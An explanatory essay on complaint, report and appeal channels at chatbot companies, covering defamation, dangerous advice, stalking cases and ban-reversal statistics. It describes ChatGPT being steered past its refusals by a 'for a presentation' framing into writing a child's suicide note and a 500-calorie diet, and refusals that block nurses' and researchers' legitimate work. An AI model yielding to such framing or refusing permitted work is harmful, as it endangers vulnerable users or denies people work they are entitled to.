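# Complaints and redress for people affected by what chatbots say

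## What is a complaint about a chatbot's output, and who can have one?

A chatbot is a program that replies to prompts in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. A chatbot's replies, whether text or images, are its outputs. A complaint is a statement to a company or public authority that an output, or a decision about an account, was wrong, made in the hope of a response. Redress is a remedy for the person wronged, such as correction, removal, reinstatement, apology or compensation. Someone with a grievance can click a thumbs-down button, fill in a company's report form, appeal against an account ban, write to a regulator or go to court. The options available and their possible results depend a good deal on who is complaining and about what.

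In 2025 doctors described a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting out table salt and then spent three months taking sodium bromide he had bought online. He arrived in an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. Bromism is bromide poisoning.

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it made up a story that he had murdered two of his children. The story correctly included his home town and the number and sex of his children. The Austrian privacy group noyb, which took his case to Norway's data protection authority, describes it in *AI hallucinations* (2025).

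In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe alleged in a California court that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to write false clinical reports portraying her as abusive and dangerous, and had then sent them to her family, friends and colleagues (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

### Users, and people with no account

The man with bromism was a user in the plain sense that he asked a question, read the answer and acted on it. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, was also a user. He sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's advice had discouraged him from seeking treatment before a pulmonary embolism nearly killed him, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Users see the conversation as it happens, can usually go back to it, and have accepted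 the company's terms. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the bromide case, a spokesperson pointed to service terms under which ChatGPT is not for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

Doe had not accepted any terms of use or typed any prompts. Only the finished reports had reached her. She wanted transcripts of the conversations behind them as "basic information she needs to protect herself", according to her filing, which Harrison Dupré quotes in *Stalker's Best Friend*. Four days after she sued, a judge told OpenAI to give her lawyers copies of the man's chat logs.

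Other people in the same position have also sued. James Gates, who survived an alleged poisoning in North Carolina, sued OpenAI in November 2026, claiming that ChatGPT had helped his estranged wife plan his murder, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn't act alone'* (2026). Survivors of the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are suing the company for negligence, as are families of the dead and the provincial government. OpenAI tried to keep the shooter's chat logs under seal, citing provincial privacy law, the police investigation and an American statute that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. On December 3, 2026, a federal judge rejected those arguments and ordered most of the logs made public, as The Canadian Press reported in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

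In all of these suits, the company and the person who allegedly did the harm had the text of the conversation. Someone in Doe's place who has not yet found a lawyer has to complain about a conversation she cannot quote. The company cannot easily give her the log, because it is another customer's private correspondence.

Holmen falls somewhere in between. He found the false story because he happened to use ChatGPT and ask about himself. He feared that somebody else might read it and believe it. If a neighbour or an employer had asked instead, he might never have heard of the answer, and so might never have complained. The term "affected person" therefore has to cover anyone whom an output harms, whether or not they have an account.

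### Complaints, appeals and the reach of a remedy

An appeal asks a company to reconsider a decision it made against a user, such as an account ban. That decision has a date, and the company can reverse it. A complaint about a chatbot's output has no such decision behind it. Nobody at OpenAI decided to call Holmen a murderer, so there is nobody to overrule and no earlier situation to restore.

The right to appeal also belongs to the account holder, whose interests may conflict directly with those of the affected person. Doe alleges that OpenAI suspended the man's account and then restored it. Under a procedure open only to users, restoring the account would count as correcting an error.

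Another question is whether a remedy should protect only the person who complains or other people too. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions* lists both kinds of request from Doe. For herself, she wanted punitive damages, a block on the man's account and any new one, a warning if he tried to get back in, and the preservation of his logs. She also made requests that would protect people she has never met, asking the court to make OpenAI stop offering therapy through ChatGPT, prevent diagnostic analyses of identifiable people, and add safeguards against reinforcing delusions.

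Either sort can succeed without the other. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model she blames, from ChatGPT in February 2026, about two months before she sued. That may have helped other people, but it retrieved none of the reports her former boyfriend had already sent out. Blocking his account, meanwhile, doesn't change the chatbot for the next stalker. It may not even keep the same person out. OpenAI says it banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, and that she set up another.

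### Why an output is not a post

Online complaint procedures mostly developed to handle posts. Somebody writes a post, and a platform stores it at an address where everyone sees the same words. A reader who objects can send the link, and a moderator can look at what the reader saw. If the moderator deletes the post, it is gone from that platform.

A language model generates each reply afresh, one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step it uses everything earlier in the conversation to calculate a probability for every possible next piece, then picks one, usually with some randomness. Two people who ask the same question can therefore get different answers, and so can one person who asks twice. The doctors in the bromide case had no access to the man's chat log and concluded that they would never know for certain what he had read. In a passage that The Jerusalem Post quotes, they wrote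 that responses "are unique and build from previous inputs".

A chatbot may not repeat an output when someone goes to check it. After noyb's complaint, the technology site Neowin put Holmen's question to ChatGPT and got a neutral reply about people called Arve Holmen with business interests in Norway, as it reported in *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*. Chance could explain the difference, but OpenAI had also changed the product in the meantime. According to its statement in the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, the complaint concerned a version to which it had since added online search. Someone outside the company can't tell from such a check whether the fault has been fixed or just didn't appear that time.

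A complaint about a chatbot's answer may be right even if the company honestly reports that it could not reproduce the answer. Suppose that a model gives a certain defamatory answer once in a hundred times, and that a reviewer asks the question ten times, each try independent of the others. The chance that the reviewer never sees the defamatory answer is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. If 10,000 members of the public ask the same question, about 100 of them will read it.

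Outputs are also usually private, so a false one has a single reader, who may have no reason to doubt it. A false post about Holmen would have had other readers, any of whom could have reported it or told him.

There is also no stored item to take down. The company may well keep a record of the conversation (the Tumbler Ridge litigation is about such records), but deleting it would not change the next person's answer. The model produces that answer from its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts, together with any instructions and search results the company supplies with the question. The weights contain no line reading "Holmen is a murderer" that an engineer could delete.

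The distinction weakens once an output leaves the chat. The reports on Doe became ordinary documents when her former boyfriend sent them, and the chatbot Grok's replies to people on the social network X are public posts from the start. Removing such a document or post does some good, but it doesn't stop the chatbot from producing another.

### What a company can change

Because there is nothing to delete, a company that accepts a complaint has to change whatever produces the outputs. It can do this in five main ways. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates for a large provider, and testing can lengthen any of them.

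| What the company changes | Typical speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation | Minutes to hours | Every new conversation in that product, as far as the model follows the instruction. Other firms that run the same model under their own instructions see no change |
| Output filter: a separate program that checks prompts or replies and blocks some of them | Hours or days for a name or phrase, weeks for a new category of harm | Whatever the filter recognises, in the products that use it. The model behind it stays the same |
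| Return to an earlier version | Hours to days, if the old version is ready to run | Everyone on the newer version. It helps only with faults that the update introduced, and it discards the update's improvements |
| Weights, through post-training: further training that shapes how the model answers people | Weeks to months | Every product that adopts the new version, often with side effects on unrelated answers. Older versions and downloaded copies keep the fault |
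| Product rule: who may use the chatbot, for what, and with which features or models | Days to months | Everyone under the rule, as far as the company enforces it |

The quick changes do not alter the model's weights, which matters for a person in Holmen's position. In an earlier case over a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI said it could block data on certain prompts but could not correct it, according to noyb, its opponent in the case. A filter on the name Arve Holmen would stop ChatGPT from repeating the murder story, but also from saying anything about the businessmen of that name whom Neowin found.

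According to noyb, ChatGPT stopped producing the story because the product was changed to search the web when someone asked who a person was. noyb argues that this is not enough, because the false data may still be inside the model and only retraining the whole model could make the erasure certain.

I would put less faith in retraining than noyb does.

 

Neowin guesses that the model produced the story by combining patterns from real crime reports. If so, there was never a false record to erase, and a retrained model could produce a story about a different crime. Retraining is still worthwhile because it can make such false stories rarer overall, but it can't guarantee that the model won't produce another one about this man.

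The five changes protect the next person who asks, but they do nothing for the man who took the bromide. A person has to decide in each case whether to provide compensation, an apology or a letter to the people who received a false report, and somebody has to run a procedure for making those decisions.

### A yardstick for complaint procedures

The United Nations set a standard for such procedures in its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under Principle 22, a business that finds it has caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in providing one. The principles are not a treaty and do not bind companies.

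Principle 31 lists eight criteria for an effective non-judicial grievance mechanism, meaning a procedure outside the courts through which people can bring a complaint and seek a remedy. A company's report form can be one, and so can a regulator's complaints desk. The criteria grew out of five pilot projects on the ground, according to Shift's *Piloting principles for effective company stakeholders grievance mechanisms* (2011). In plain words, they ask that a mechanism be:

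- Legitimate: the people it is for can trust it, and someone answers for its fair conduct.
- Accessible: those people know that it exists, and anyone who faces a particular barrier gets help.
- Predictable: the procedure is clear, with a rough time for each stage and a known range of outcomes.
- Equitable: complainants can get the information, advice and expertise they need to take part on fair terms.
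- Transparent: the parties hear how their case is going, and the public learns how well the mechanism performs.
- Rights-compatible: outcomes and remedies accord with internationally recognised human rights.
- A source of continuous learning: whoever runs it uses past complaints to improve it and to prevent further harm.
- Based on engagement and dialogue: whoever runs it consults the people it is for, and tries to settle grievances by talking with them.

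The last of these applies only to company-level mechanisms. Equitability is probably the hardest to achieve for chatbots, because an affected person who doesn't have the conversation lacks the main piece of evidence. Through continuous learning, a single complaint can lead to changes that protect everybody.

A 2017 United Nations report on access to remedy noted that the Guiding Principles set criteria for the mechanisms without explaining what amounts to an effective remedy. Seven of the eight criteria concern how a procedure runs, and only rights-compatibility bears directly on what the complainant gets. A company could do well on most of them by acknowledging every report within a day, publishing its figures and consulting its users every year, even if hardly anyone who complained received a correction or a payment.

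## What channels do chatbot companies offer, and what happens to what is sent?

Claude, the chatbot made by the American company Anthropic, has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for rating its answers. Users can sometimes add a comment to a rating. A report takes more effort, because the sender uses a menu or a web form to tell the company that an output is illegal, harmful or against the company's policy. Users can also appeal when the company has acted against them.

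### What happens to a rating

If someone using Claude at home presses thumbs down on a piece of medical advice, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, along with any associated style settings and preferences, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* It does not store files from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copied their text into the chat. Before using the conversation, Anthropic unlinks it from the user's ID, such as an email address. It may then use the conversation to check how well its services work, conduct research, study user behaviour and train its models.

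Cutting the link between a chat record and the user protects people who have been discussing an illness or a divorce, but it also makes it hard for the company to respond to a rating. An employee who reads the record and sees that the advice was dangerous can't easily warn the user or ask what happened next, unless the user typed a name into the chat.

Anthropic also promises not to combine a rated conversation with the user's other conversations. This too protects privacy, but some harms build up over many chats. In a case like the bromide poisoning, a reviewer who saw only one conversation might find an odd answer about salt substitutes and no sign that anyone was acting on it.

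A separate business edition of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* sets out different rules for companies that buy Claude for their staff. Anthropic does not train on their conversations by default, but clicking a thumbs rating allows it to use the rated conversation. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch ratings off for everyone. This prevents employees from sharing confidential work by rating a conversation, but it also removes their easiest way to report a problem.

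OpenAI treats ratings in much the same way. ChatGPT users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but if they give a response a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation, not just that response, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training data.

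Only signed-in users of Google's chatbot, Gemini, can rate an answer with its "Good response" and "Bad response" buttons. Specially trained teams review the feedback together with the conversation, and Google keeps reviewed material for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. If a user has turned off the setting that saves activity, Google collects the last 24 hours of chats along with the feedback, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Those chats give reviewers some of the context that Anthropic leaves out, though a user may not expect to share them by rating one answer.

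Microsoft's operations teams review the feedback that people send about its chatbot Copilot, according to a company transparency note (Microsoft, 2026). Its models can also learn from an "aggregated set" of thumbs-up and thumbs-down selections, according to Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*. In an aggregate, a click from someone seriously harmed by an answer counts the same as a click from someone who disliked the tone.

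None of the four companies promises to reply to a rating. By the UN's criteria, a rating is accessible, and it may contribute to continuous learning. But the sender gets no decision and no remedy, so it is hard to call it a grievance mechanism.

### What happens to a report

To report an answer to OpenAI, a user taps thumbs down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", and follows the prompts, according to the company's instructions. If the user stops after tapping thumbs down, OpenAI receives only a rating. Shared conversations, advertisements and GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT that users build and can publish in a store) have their own report options. OpenAI also has a web form for reporting conversations, single responses, shared links, GPTs and forum posts.

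OpenAI uses automated systems and a trained team of experts to review reports, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. If they find a violation, the company can choose from the enforcement actions listed in OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*:

- limit or terminate someone's access to its products
- warn the user
- stop a user from sharing particular content
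- block certain search results
- restrict access to a GPT or its place in the store
- remove forum posts or restrict access to the forums

The list does not include retraining the model or correcting a false statement. Most of the actions deal with what a user has done or published, like those a social media platform takes. They suit Jane Doe's complaint fairly well, because she wanted OpenAI to block a particular man's account. They suit Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint much less well, because he broke no rule by asking ChatGPT who he was, and the false murder story was neither a shared link nor a GPT.

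OpenAI says its Model Quality team may review reported web domains and other content, and may apply filters or other measures to keep ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources in future. This is the nearest thing to a correction. It could help someone whom ChatGPT has defamed by repeating an unreliable website, but it would do little about a story the model had made up.

A report can still reach the training data. Users send reports through the thumbs-down button, so they also count as feedback, and OpenAI may train on the conversation attached to any feedback. It can do so without ruling on the complaint or finding that the answer was wrong, and the person who reported it cannot tell whether the conversation was used to train a later model.

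OpenAI aims to review reports "as quickly as possible" and says it will tell the sender whether it took enforcement action, "as appropriate", which leaves the company to decide who hears back. Even a full reply would only cover enforcement, so Holmen could be correctly told that OpenAI had taken no action and still not know whether ChatGPT would keep calling him a murderer. OpenAI also warns that people who misuse the process, for instance by sending manifestly unfounded notices, may face action.

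People can use Anthropic's web form to request the removal or restriction of content they believe breaks its usage policy or local law. Shared Claude conversations also have a report button, according to Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*. For safety problems, Anthropic asks for an email with enough detail for its staff to reproduce them. This request is sensible when a user has found a prompt that reliably gets past the safeguards, but it is harder to meet for a defamatory answer that appears only once in a hundred tries.

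Website owners get a more definite remedy. They can ask Anthropic to block their web address from Claude's outputs if they can prove they own it, for example with a domain registration receipt. Someone defamed by another person's website can't supply that proof, so they have to use the general form or persuade the site's owner to act.

Google separates legal complaints from ratings. According to Google, a user can open the menu under a Gemini response, choose "Report legal issue" and select a reason. Gmail, Docs and Google's other Workspace apps also have a "Report abuse" option. Google adds the prompts, the response, and any documents and emails Gemini was using as context to the report. This gives reviewers much better evidence, but some of it may be other people's correspondence.

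Copilot users can send ordinary complaints through its Report and Feedback features and legal ones through a "Report a Concern" page, according to Microsoft's terms of use (2025). In the same terms, Microsoft describes Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and tells users not to rely on it for important advice. Meta says it has a form for reporting a source or link that its assistant, Meta AI, used in a response. Such a complaint is easier to check than one about a disputed sentence, since a reviewer can open the link and read it.

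### Reporting without an account

Someone who never saw the conversation cannot use its thumbs-down button. Anthropic invites reports from any "member of the public" about content that another user shares publicly or that the person receives in a Claude output. Read literally, neither description covers Doe, because the reports about her circulated privately and outside any chatbot. She might still be able to submit a complaint through the form.

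xAI, which makes Grok, has a procedure for reporting intimate images or videos published without consent. The person opens the menu under the content, presses "Report Issue", selects the category and explains why the material shows them or someone they are allowed to represent. No Grok or xAI account is necessary, according to xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content*. But the steps start from a chat in the Grok sidebar, an image in the user's dashboard or a public link, so someone without an account needs the public link. The victim probably doesn't have one if a classmate made the picture and shared it as a file.

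Meta's most useful route for outsiders is a privacy form. The sender gives a country, a name and an email address but does not need to log in, according to Tom's Guide's *How to stop Facebook from training its AI on your data*. One of the form's three options is for a concern about personal information in a response from Meta's AI. The sender adds the relevant prompts and screenshots, according to All About Cookies' *How to Opt Out of Meta AI Training*. An outsider who has only heard about the response has no prompts or screenshots to add. Global News reported that Meta reviews these requests and does not grant them automatically.

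Meta's rules for removing photos and videos that other people post in Meta AI and Vibes, its short-video app, depend on the age of the person shown. According to Meta, a parent can request removal for a child under 13, but teenagers aged 13 to 17 must make the request themselves unless they are mentally or physically unable to. This gives teenagers some control over their own images, but a parent cannot file a privacy report for a 14-year-old who is too ashamed to do it.

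Google comes closest to what Holmen wanted. Google says people can ask it to correct inaccurate personal data in Gemini's responses where privacy law gives them that right, either through its Help Centre or from the menu under a response. The Help Centre route is useful to people who don't use Gemini because it doesn't start from a conversation. Anthropic also lists an email address for correction requests under its privacy policy. In practice, the correction might just be a filter on the person's name.

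### Appeals against bans and warnings

A banned Claude user must log in with the banned account to reach and fill out the appeal form. Anthropic says its Safeguards team, which enforces the usage policy, can then investigate the ban further. Users who have only received a warning write to an email address instead. If an organisation's account is on hold because of unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing can press "Request a review".

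The chats are often the main evidence in a dispute over a ban. Anthropic lets banned users export their data, but may restrict what they can see depending on the violation. A user accused of something serious may therefore have to argue from memory, while the reviewer has the chats.

OpenAI sends an appeal link in the email that announces the ban. It says that users who can't open that email can use a web form, and that those who never received one should contact the Help Centre chat. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* states that this chat is an AI interface for users in the EU, so a banned user there may have to explain the problem to a chatbot first. There is also a telephone number.

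OpenAI asks users who appeal for their user and organisation IDs and any relevant context about how they used the service. If they think someone broke into their account, it also asks for the dates and details of any unauthorised card charges. This helps a customer whose account a thief used to run up a bill more than a novelist whose violent chapter set off an automated check, because the novelist mainly needs to know which passage set it off. OpenAI says only that it "may" notify users with details and reasons for its decision, and that it "may reassess" after an appeal. If the appeal succeeds, OpenAI reverses the action.

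Users can appeal warnings through the same link or form, according to OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* The appeal matters because further violations after a warning can lead to a permanent ban. OpenAI also says that people who build GPTs can appeal inside the product when the company stops distributing one of their GPTs.

Microsoft gives the most detail about its process. According to Microsoft's *Appeals*, which covers the company's services in general, users have six months to appeal, human reviewers reconsider the reason for the action and any new information, and Microsoft emails the result after roughly 14 days. Users find out from the notice of enforcement whether and how they can appeal, but the Copilot terms allow Microsoft to suspend access "at any time and without notice". Users who get no notice can still use the Report a Concern form to explain what Microsoft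 got wrong and why.

None of this helps Doe. OpenAI's appeals cover enforcement based on "your content or activity", so if the company rejected a report from her, she could only send another report.

### Wrong ages and refused answers

ChatGPT estimates whether an account holder is under 18 from signals such as the topics discussed, the times of day the person is active and the age of the account. If the person seems to be under 18, OpenAI applies extra restrictions, even if the user has given an adult's date of birth. OpenAI promised in *Our approach to age prediction* that adults restricted by mistake will "always have a fast, simple way" to regain full access with a selfie.

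A ChatGPT user can correct a wrong age prediction through Persona, an outside company that checks identity. Depending on the country, the user takes a live selfie, uploads a government ID or does both. Persona deletes the material within seven days and gives OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the ID or selfie, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. After a successful check, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting that person's age. This appeal process is unusually good because the question is narrow, the user knows what evidence will settle it, and success restores what the user lost.

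It is less universal than the promise suggested. Verification is not available to every account, and a fault in the mobile apps has shown the option to people who can't use it, OpenAI admits. Adults whom an updated prediction has moved into the teenage version can verify at any time, while others have to check whether the option is open to them. Users who reach the limit of unsuccessful attempts must contact support, and the restrictions may stay in place, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*

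The burden of correcting a mistake falls on the person the system misjudged. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*, many users mind the extra click less than having to give more personal details to correct the chatbot's mistake. The procedure also only corrects the error of treating an adult as a teenager. OpenAI does not show the verification option to accounts it already treats as adult, so a 15-year-old whom the system takes for 30 can't use it to get the teenage protections. A worried parent could write to the privacy address OpenAI gives for questions about age prediction.

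None of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft describes a way to appeal when a chatbot refuses to answer. Anthropic comes closest, inviting emails from people who find that its safety mechanisms are spoiling their use of Claude, in the same passage where it asks for reports of safety problems. These emails help Anthropic adjust the system, but the sender does not get a ruling on whether Claude should have answered.

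An answer on Microsoft's public support forum, in the thread *My Copilot service has been suspended in error*, gives similar advice. It tells users to report unexpected blocking through the feedback feature so that Microsoft can improve the filters. It also warns them not to keep rephrasing a blocked image request in ways that might look like an attempt to bypass the filters. A user whose innocent request is blocked therefore has no way to appeal and may look suspicious for trying again.

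Copilot can also lock a user out automatically for an hour. According to Alex-L (2025), a moderator on the same forum, access then returns without anyone reviewing the case, and a user who thinks the lockout was a mistake can report it. If such a report took the 14 days that Microsoft estimates for appeals, the answer would come nearly two weeks after the lockout ended.

Refusals are treated differently from bans partly because the user can often ask again or go to another chatbot. Formally reviewing every refusal would also be an enormous and mostly pointless task. This argument is weaker for a nurse or a security researcher whose requests are blocked by the same filter every day. For them, the refusals work much like a standing decision, and a company could review how it handles that category of request instead of the single answer.

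### The companies compared

Character.AI, whose users converse with invented characters, appears to offer the least formal procedure. ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Terms of Service*, an outside commentary, reports that the company's terms describe no appeals process, although the company has a support ticket system. This evidence is thin because companies often put such procedures in help pages rather than in their terms. In the table, "unclear" marks a point that the guidance named above does not settle.

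| Company and chatbot | Rating | Report form | Route for non-users | Promised deadline | Promised reply | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude | Thumbs; whole conversation kept up to 5 years | Web form; button on shared chats | Same web form | None | To appeals, "as soon as we can" | Form after login for bans; email for warnings |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Thumbs; whole conversation may go into training | Thumbs-down menu; web form | Web form | None | To reports, "as appropriate"; to appeals | Emailed link or web form, for bans and warnings |
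| Google, Gemini | Good or bad response; reviewed feedback kept up to 3 years | "Report legal issue" menu | Help Centre request about personal data | None | None | Unclear |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Thumbs; staff review feedback | Report feature; Report a Concern page | Unclear | About 14 days for appeals, as an estimate | Result of an appeal by email | Report a Concern form |
| Meta, Meta AI | Unclear | Forms for sources, posts and privacy | Privacy form without login | None | Unclear | Unclear |
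| xAI, Grok | Unclear | "Report Issue" menu | Same menu, with a public link, for intimate images | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Character.AI | Unclear | Support ticket | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None in its terms |

The only deadline in the table's deadline column is Microsoft's 14 days, which applies to people contesting an action against themselves. None of the companies whose position is clear gives a deadline for reports of false or dangerous answers. Anthropic says in a notice on its appeals page that replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch and more email, but it doesn't say how long they normally take.

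## How often do the companies answer, and how often do they reverse themselves?

In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, sent OpenAI 20 reports about dangerous ChatGPT answers and got one reply in two weeks. Better data exists on appeals against bans. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

### Twenty reports and one reply

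CCDH's researchers opened a ChatGPT account for "Mimi", an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. On September 16 they used it for two conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. In some prompts they said the material was for a presentation, to get past the chatbot's reluctance. ChatGPT wrote a fictional goodbye note from Mimi to her parents and laid out a five-day version of a 500-calorie diet.

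The next day the researchers reported the 20 most harmful answers one by one, using the web form that OpenAI recommends in its guidance on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that sets duties for online intermediaries. They then watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

OpenAI replied only once, on September 24. The reply did not identify the report it was answering, address the fact that ChatGPT had produced the material, or offer a next step or any way to pursue the matter. A parent helping a real person in Mimi's position could not have learned from it whether ChatGPT would write her another goodbye note.

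One reply to 20 reports is limited evidence of how often OpenAI answers. All the reports came from one account on one day, so OpenAI may have handled them as a batch and meant its reply to cover all of them. Even if the reports had been independent, the result would be compatible with a true reply rate of up to about 25%. OpenAI may also have read reports that it didn't answer.

The researchers also wrote their prompts to draw out harmful answers. That makes the test a poor guide to what ChatGPT usually tells teenagers, but it matters less when judging whether OpenAI replies to complaints. A reviewer might have decided that the presentation justified some of the answers, and could have told Mimi so.

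CCDH's account includes no comment from OpenAI. When the account came out in late October, the European Commission was considering whether to put ChatGPT under the DSA's stricter rules for the largest search engines, according to Brandstätter (2025), in *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*. A more convincing test would send reports from many accounts to several companies over several weeks, and would include ordinary grievances, such as a false statement about a private person.

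### What the EU counts measure

The DSA makes companies publish counts of the reports they receive and the action they take. OpenAI puts its numbers in spreadsheets and explains them in its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. The letter covers ChatGPT, its search feature, GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora. The counting rules make the numbers a poor guide to what happens to someone who complains.

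According to the letter, OpenAI sorts reports by the category the sender chose, even if its reviewers later find a different violation. If they find none, they close the report without further action. The letter does not mention telling the sender. OpenAI also counts warnings to users as suspensions of service, so a "suspended" user in the spreadsheets may have received only a warning.

The figures for speed can also mislead. OpenAI reports the median time to take action, and for a broad category it uses the median of the subcategories' medians, regardless of how many reports each contains. If one subcategory had 1,000 reports and a median of 100 hours, and the only other one had two reports and a median of zero, the figure for the category would be 50 hours, even though nearly all the reports were in the slower subcategory. Even when a report leads to quick action, its sender may hear nothing.

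The counts in Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) cover May to December 2025 and only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the DSA. The company adds that the official templates do not always suit a service like Claude. A low count could therefore mean that few people complained, or that most complaints fell outside the report's scope.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives worldwide figures for government data requests and child-safety reports, but none for bans or appeals. OpenAI said in its 2024 DSA report that a human agent reviews appeals against account terminations.

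### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes worldwide figures twice a year. The latest are in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The earlier ones are in the January 2026 and August 2025 editions of the same page and in *Platform Security* (2025). The last two columns are calculated from Anthropic's rounded numbers.

| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
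|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

A reversal rate should be the share of decided appeals in which the company overturned its original decision. Anthropic does not say how many appeals it has decided, so the last column divides reversals by all the appeals it received. If a quarter of the early 2026 appeals were still undecided at the end of June, the true rate for that period would be about 14%. Some of the reversals may also come from appeals filed in the previous half-year.

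Between late 2025 and early 2026, bans and appeals both rose roughly eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold, more than the growth in bans and appeals alone can explain. Anthropic may have started using a detection method that flagged more innocent people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to accept users' explanations.

The kinds of ban in the count may also have changed. Anthropic's 2025 pages described bans for breaking its usage policy. Since January 2026 it has also listed bans for breaching its terms of service and its policy on supported regions, and mistakes in those bans may be easier to prove. But Anthropic also used the new wording with its figures for late 2025, when the rate was only 3.3%, so this change can't be the whole explanation.

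Anthropic received about 280 appeals a day in late 2025 and about 2,200 a day in the following half-year. This volume helps explain why the company warns on its appeals page that replies may be slow.

The error rate among all of Anthropic's bans could be far below 10.6%. About 96 or 97 of every 100 bans in early 2026 drew no appeal, and the people who appeal are unlikely to be typical of everyone banned. A student who has lost a term's notes has a good reason to appeal, especially if the ban was a mistake, while someone who runs a thousand spam accounts may just open more.

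It could also be higher, because innocent people give up too. Some will miss the email or move to another chatbot, and others may not want to argue with a company that has just accused them.

If every reversal was correct, at least 42,000 of the 11.4 million bans were mistakes, or about 0.4%. The figures set no useful upper limit. If 1% of the bans that nobody appealed were also wrong, there would be about 110,000 more mistakes, more than twice the number of accounts Anthropic restored. If 10.6% were wrong, there would be almost 1.2 million more.

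Anthropic could estimate how many unappealed bans were mistaken by having reviewers re-examine a random sample of them. With 2,000 cases and a true error rate of 1%, the estimate would usually fall within half a percentage point of that rate. The reviewers would have to be good, though, because a mistaken ban that a careless reviewer upholds is counted as justified.

### Jane Doe's report

The figures for appeals leave out people like Jane Doe, who wanted OpenAI to ban someone else. Her case is a useful test because her report was unusually good. The events before her lawsuit are alleged in *Complaint* (2026), which her lawyers, Edelson PC, filed in San Francisco on April 9.

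On August 28, 2025, an automated system flagged her former boyfriend's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and OpenAI deactivated it. He appealed immediately. Later that day OpenAI said it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding its decision and would consider no more appeals. The next day it apologised, said it had deactivated the account incorrectly and restored his access.

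According to the complaint, a human member of the safety team restored the account although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". The evidence for this is thin. Doe's lawyers had no chat logs when they wrote the complaint, and the emails they quote do not say who decided to restore the account. The conversation title comes from a screenshot that the man sent Doe around September 25, four weeks after OpenAI restored his account.

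Doe knew about the appeal only because the man had blind-copied her on his emails to OpenAI. In one, he linked to a ChatGPT report that scored her behaviour and gave her full name. OpenAI's Trust and Safety team replied with advice about logging in to the correct account.

On November 13 Doe forwarded another of his emails to the company's Trust and Safety and support addresses. She gave his name and email address and described him as her stalker. She explained how he was using ChatGPT to harass her, asked for a permanent ban and offered further documents. Most outsiders could not have supplied this much information, and OpenAI could have used the email address to find his conversations.

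A support agent who signed as "Jomar" answered the next day, calling the report "extremely serious and troubling" and saying OpenAI was carefully reviewing the information. Doe says she heard nothing more and that OpenAI did nothing about the account. On December 31 the man left her a voicemail threatening her with prison or injury to her legs. She alleges that on the same day he used ChatGPT to encode a message saying he had no evidence that she was alive, and sent it to her and her family. Police arrested him in January on charges that included bomb threats.

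A test like CCDH's would count Doe's report as answered within a day. A reply rate is therefore of little use unless it separates acknowledgements from decisions.

OpenAI had reasons to be cautious. An angry former partner could invent a report to get someone banned, and telling Doe what it had done about the account would have revealed information about another customer. But OpenAI could still have investigated, and written to her when it had finished.

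Doe got further by suing. When she asked for an emergency order the day after filing, OpenAI agreed to block the account but refused her other requests, according to The Decoder. A spokesperson said the company had identified and blocked the relevant accounts and was looking into the lawsuit. On April 13 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a May 6 hearing on a longer injunction, Bloomberg Government reported. Doe had first asked for a ban five months earlier.

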